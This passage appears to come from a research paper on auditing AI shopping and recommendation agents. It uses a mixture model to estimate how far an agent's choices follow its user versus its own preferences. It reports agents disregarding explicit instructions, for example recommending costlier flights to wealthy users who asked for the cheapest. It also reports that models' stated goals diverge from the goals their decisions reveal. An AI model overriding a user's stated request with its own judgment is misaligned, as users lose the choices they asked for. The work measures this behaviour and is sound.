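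Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, tested 17 models as agents that had to add the better of two products to a shopping cart. The researchers used 50 pairs of products and ten persuasive messages, such as "This product is a best seller!", and attached each message to the first product, the second or neither. They ran more than 80,000 trials, and 30 people made 1,500 of the same choices. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the probability of choosing a product.

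| Chooser | Higher rated | Cheaper | Has a persuasive message | Viewed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 | 4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 | −9.2 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 | 16.7 |
| o4 Mini | 81.2 | 12.4 | 8.5 | 11.1 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 2.9 | −0.9 | 0.5 | 88.8 |

Apart from a few models that choose mainly by position, the agents lean the same way as people but much more strongly. Under the mixture model, this difference in strength would count as a large departure. With an effect of 81 points, o4 Mini picks the lower-rated product about 9% of the time, while people pick it about 48% of the time. If the people's pooled choices were ρH, compliance could be at most 0.09/0.48, or about 0.2, so the own share would be at least 80%. This doesn't measure disobedience, because the agents had no instructions from these people. But an auditor who compared a very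 consistent agent with an inconsistent user would also find a large departure, even if both leaned the same way.

Larger gaps in price or rating did not make the effects much stronger, which is hard to reconcile with a single Luce rule. Suppose an agent picks the better-rated of any two products 80% of the time, however far apart their ratings are. With three products, the odds are then 4 to 1 that it picks the best over the middle one, and 4 to 1 that it picks the middle one over the worst. Under a Luce rule, these odds multiply to 16 to 1, so the agent would pick the best over the worst 94% of the time rather than 80%.

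Two different mixtures fit the 80%. The agent might follow the ratings in 80% of its choices and deliberately reverse them in the other 20%, or it might follow them in 60% and choose at random in 40%. With all three products on the menu, the first agent would never pick the middle one, while the second would pick it 13% of the time. Cherep and colleagues tested six models on 20 sets of three products, but they did so to check the size of the effects, not to compare the same odds across menus.

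### When the user states a preference

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* also reports trials in which the prompt specified a budget, a colour or a brand, and exactly one product on the page qualified. The newest models almost never chose wrongly. These trials come close to measuring α directly, because the user is a synthetic principal who always wants one particular product. The researchers ran 50 trials for each task and category, and 50 trials without a mistake rule out an error rate above about 6%. If the agent's own rule would pick the required product one time in eight, that limit means an own share of at most 7%.

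The researchers also tested agents on products that were identical except that one was slightly cheaper or slightly better rated, without telling the agent what to prioritise. No sensible goal would favour the other products, so wrong choices suggest lapses or position effects. GPT-4.1 missed the cheaper product about 9% of the time when the price difference was small. When the ratings differed by 0.1, GPT-4o missed the better-rated product 72% of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash never did. If GPT-4.1's mistakes came from picking at random among eight products, it picked at random in about 10% of its choices. An auditor whose principal always wanted the cheapest product would report that 10% as the agent's own share.

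Instructions were less effective at reducing the effect of position. Telling the agents to ignore position barely helped. Telling them to also prioritise price made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" label, but some of the position effect remained.

An auditor could get α from a pair of conditions like these. If the agent's choices under the default prompt are ρA, and the auditor knows what the principal would choose, then

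α = [ρAI(x,S) − ρA(x,S)] ÷ [ρH(x,S) − ρA(x,S)].

Suppose an agent picks the cheapest product 25% of the time by default and 90% of the time for a user who always wants it. Its compliance is then (0.90 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or 87%. This calculation doesn't assume a logit model, but the auditor has to trust that the default prompt reveals the right v.

Cherep and colleagues gave six models short descriptions of a user, such as "The user is on a tight budget." When the description said that the user highly valued expert recommendations, the agents nearly always bought the recommended product, with little regard for price or rating. When it said that the user didn't trust experts, the effect of a recommendation almost disappeared. The agents therefore take the principal into account, so α isn't zero. But these descriptions don't specify ρH. Someone on a tight budget might still pay a dollar more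 for a much better product, so an agent that always buys the cheaper one could be following her wishes or exaggerating them.

### Instructions and inferred wealth

*Et Tu, Brute?* tested whether agents stick to a request when they know more about the user than the request mentions. The researchers created 32 fictional users, all named Alex, one for each combination of five two-level attributes, including wealth, employment and health. In each of about 325,000 runs, one of thirteen models recommended five flights, health insurance plans or PhD programmes from a list of 200. Depending on the condition, the agent could look up the user's profile, read some of the user's emails or see no personal information.

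Eight of the models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users in every domain with usable results. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gaps when it could look up the full profile, at $198 per flight and $284 a month for insurance. These averages include requests that stated no price preference, such as "Find me a flight". In those cases the agent may be making a reasonable guess about u, since wealthier travellers may well want more comfort.

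That explanation doesn't work when the user asks for the cheapest flight. Gemini 2.5 Flash still recommended flights averaging $336 for wealthy users and $128 for low-income users. The gap was $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8.

These averages give a lower limit on the own share if we treat each list of five flights as one choice. An obedient agent would recommend the five cheapest flights, which can't average more than $128 because the lists for low-income users averaged that much. No list could average more than $883, the price of the most expensive flight. For the average to reach $336, Gemini must have departed from the instruction in at least (336 − 128)/(883 − 128), or 27%, of its lists for wealthy users. The same reasoning gives lower limits of 2.7% for GPT-5 and 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, if we take the reported gaps as exact. The true shares are probably much higher, since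 a disobedient list would rarely consist of the most expensive flights.

These averages don't show why the gap exists. Gemini might disobey wealthy users more often, in which case α depends on the user, or it might disobey everyone equally often but choose more expensive flights for the wealthy, in which case v does. The researchers suspect a third explanation, that the agent interprets "cheapest" relative to what it thinks the user can afford. With the instruction as the benchmark for u, even this misreading adds to the own share. The wording may be part of the problem, since a numerical price limit brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

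Hiding the user's finances also reduced the flight gap, to between −$11 and $17 for all 13 models. Hiding employment or health didn't reliably reduce the gap, which sometimes grew. Checking only which files the agent opened would mislead an auditor. GPT-5-nano looked up the user's finances in 87% of runs and had a gap of $13, while Qwen3.5-9B did so in 95% of runs and had a gap of $138.

### Recovering one set of costs

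Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, estimated language models' preferences in medical decisions. A model read a description of a patient and could diagnose a disease, rule it out or defer the decision. In a separate prompt, the researchers asked it for the probability that the patient had the disease. They needed both answers because deferring could reflect uncertainty about the facts or a strong preference for avoiding mistakes.

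The researchers assumed that a missed disease, a false alarm and a deferral each have a fixed cost. For example, suppose a missed disease costs five times as much as a false alarm and a deferral costs half as much. A chooser who minimises expected cost would then rule the disease out below a probability of 10%, defer between 10% and 50%, and diagnose it above 50%. The points at which a model switches from one decision to another therefore reveal the ratios between its costs. A logit model allows for some randomness around these points, with choice probabilities proportional to

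exp(−expected cost ÷ β),

where a larger β means noisier choices.

Doubling β and every cost leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so the absolute size of the costs can't be inferred from choices. The researchers set β to 1 and compared only the ratios between costs. By this standard, the agent with weights 9, 4 and 1 has the same preferences as the traveller and half as much noise, although it is misaligned under Suleymanov's definition.

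The researchers also asked the models to state their costs. The table shows how often a model's decisions minimised expected cost, averaged over four medical tasks.

| Costs used | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | GPT-5, high reasoning | Llama 4 Scout | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the model | 24% | 58% | 55% | 41% |
| Fitted to its decisions | 82% | 75% | 61% | 73% |
| Fitted, with the disease probability given in the prompt | 90% | 99% | 91% | 99% |

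An auditor shouldn't take v from an agent's own description of its goals. But the comparison gives the fitted costs an advantage, because the researchers chose them to match these same decisions. Fitted costs can also match a model's decisions well without revealing how it weighs missed diseases against false alarms. Some models deferred nearly every time in some tasks, which any sufficiently low cost of deferral would explain.

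When the prompt specified which costs to use, the fitted ratios usually moved in the right direction, but often by too little or too much. They moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning, and DeepSeek R1 did worst on this measure. When they moved too little, the model may have been alternating between the requested costs and its own, or blending them in every decision. Yamin and colleagues fitted only one set of costs at a time, so their estimates can't distinguish these possibilities or give α. Moving too far is harder to explain, since both alternating and blending would normally leave the model between its old costs and the requested ones.

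Another result suggests that instructions may not give auditors a valid exclusion restriction. When the researchers gave models the true probability of disease, which should change only their beliefs, the fitted costs changed too, and the cost of deferral rose relative to the cost of errors. The researchers also predicted how much each model's decisions would improve. Their predictions had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual improvements when they assumed that only beliefs changed, and 0.75 when they allowed costs to change as well. An instruction to follow the traveller more strictly could likewise change v, u or both, as well as α.

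### What an agent's log reveals about its users

Gupta asked how u varies among customers, rather than how often an agent follows it. For example, two customers might book the same hotel through their agents, one because it is quiet and the other because it is near a meeting. The bookings are identical, so the hotel can't learn from them whether to invest in soundproofing or transport.

Gupta gives an exact condition, the row-space condition, for when a log is enough to answer such a question. The company must be able to give each logged action a score so that, for every type of customer, the agent's average score equals the value of the improvement to that type. The average score over the whole log then equals the average value to customers, whatever the mix of types. Otherwise, some mixes of customers with different average values would produce the same log.

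For example, suppose there are two types of customer, and with both types the agent takes one action 80% of the time and another 20%. An improvement is worth −0.3 to the first type and 0.5 to the second. Any scoring of the two actions gives both types the same average score, so the value of the improvement could be anywhere from −0.3 to 0.5.

GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano received a total of 4,800 requests from synthetic customers of four types. In 18 comparisons per model, Gupta tried to work out from the logged actions which of two improvements the customers would value more. All 36 intervals included zero, so no comparison identified the more valued improvement. An algorithm that always made the best choice for the customer did no better, so even perfect compliance would not have made these logs informative enough.

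In a follow-up with 2,400 more requests, the models reported which attribute mattered most to each customer. These reports resolved three of nine comparisons per model, while the same number of logged actions resolved none. A simple program that read the preferences directly from the input resolved seven of nine, because Gupta no longer had to allow for errors in the models' reports. Each type of synthetic customer had a different top priority, so knowing that priority identified the type, which is unlikely to be true of real customers.

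Auditors should keep the instructions an agent received along with its choices. Explicit preferences in a field log could resolve the label swap by showing which goals are the agent's and which are the principal's.

### Whether the choices satisfy IIA

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) scored models on six axioms of utility theory. Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) was the weakest axiom across all the models, which largely satisfied the other five. Their IIA scores varied closely with their scores on reflexivity, which requires an option to be exactly as good as itself. Position bias could lower both scores, and all but one of the open-weight models favoured the first option on the list. Some of the violations may therefore come from the order of the list rather than from competing goals.

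This is a problem for the Luce Alignment Model even if order explains only part of it. The study concerns models' preferences without a principal. If those choices violate IIA, ρA isn't a Luce rule, and the exact formulas for α no longer apply. The Apple Watch test by Chang and colleagues, which rejected every random utility model, is further evidence against a Luce rule.

*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) examines the same question in jev-1.13.0, a commercial model built specifically for making decisions. The model takes a text, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option. The researchers registered their test in advance and knew of no earlier direct measurement on a model of this kind. Companies compare these probabilities across requests and use them to trigger further actions, which makes sense only if the probabilities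 don't depend much on which other options were listed.

If a model returns probabilities, an auditor would not need thousands of repeated choices to estimate them. But jev-1.13.0 rounds its probabilities to the nearest 0.01, which can easily hide small violations of IIA. In the three-hotel example, if the agent's probabilities on the full menu and the pair were rounded this way, the Δ/Φ formula would give about 7% when the true own share is 10%, and zero when it is 1%.

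### What a fit of the mixture would need

The existing experiments each lack something different.

| Experiment | Nearest quantity in the model | What an estimate of α would still need |
|---|---|---|
| *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* | v, under a default prompt | A principal with known choice probabilities on the same pages |
| Cherep and colleagues | v, and the response to a stated preference | Choice probabilities for the users described |
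| *Et Tu, Brute?* | Departure from an instruction | What the agent's own rule would recommend to each user |
| Yamin and colleagues | A single set of weights for all choices | A fit with two sets of weights |
| Gupta | How u varies among customers | The same options for every type of customer |

The experiment by Ellis and Huang has real people as principals, but each of them saw each pair of lotteries only once.

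A small experiment could supply all of this. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* calculated a model's choice probabilities from the scores it assigns to each possible one-word answer, which avoids repeated sampling. Four hotels give 11 menus of two or more, and these can be written as 60 ordered lists. An auditor could run every list under the default prompt and for each of three synthetic principals with explicit Luce weights, using 240 prompts in all. Averaging over the orders would remove most of the position effect from the estimates, and comparing the orders would show how large that effect was.

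The default prompt would give a first estimate of v, and the three principals would give α on each menu without relying on that estimate. If α differed between menus, or the agent's probabilities didn't change linearly as the principal changed, the auditor would know the mixture model was wrong. The main limitation is that one-word answers leave no room for reasoning, so the auditor would have to repeat at least part of the test with the agent working as it normally does.
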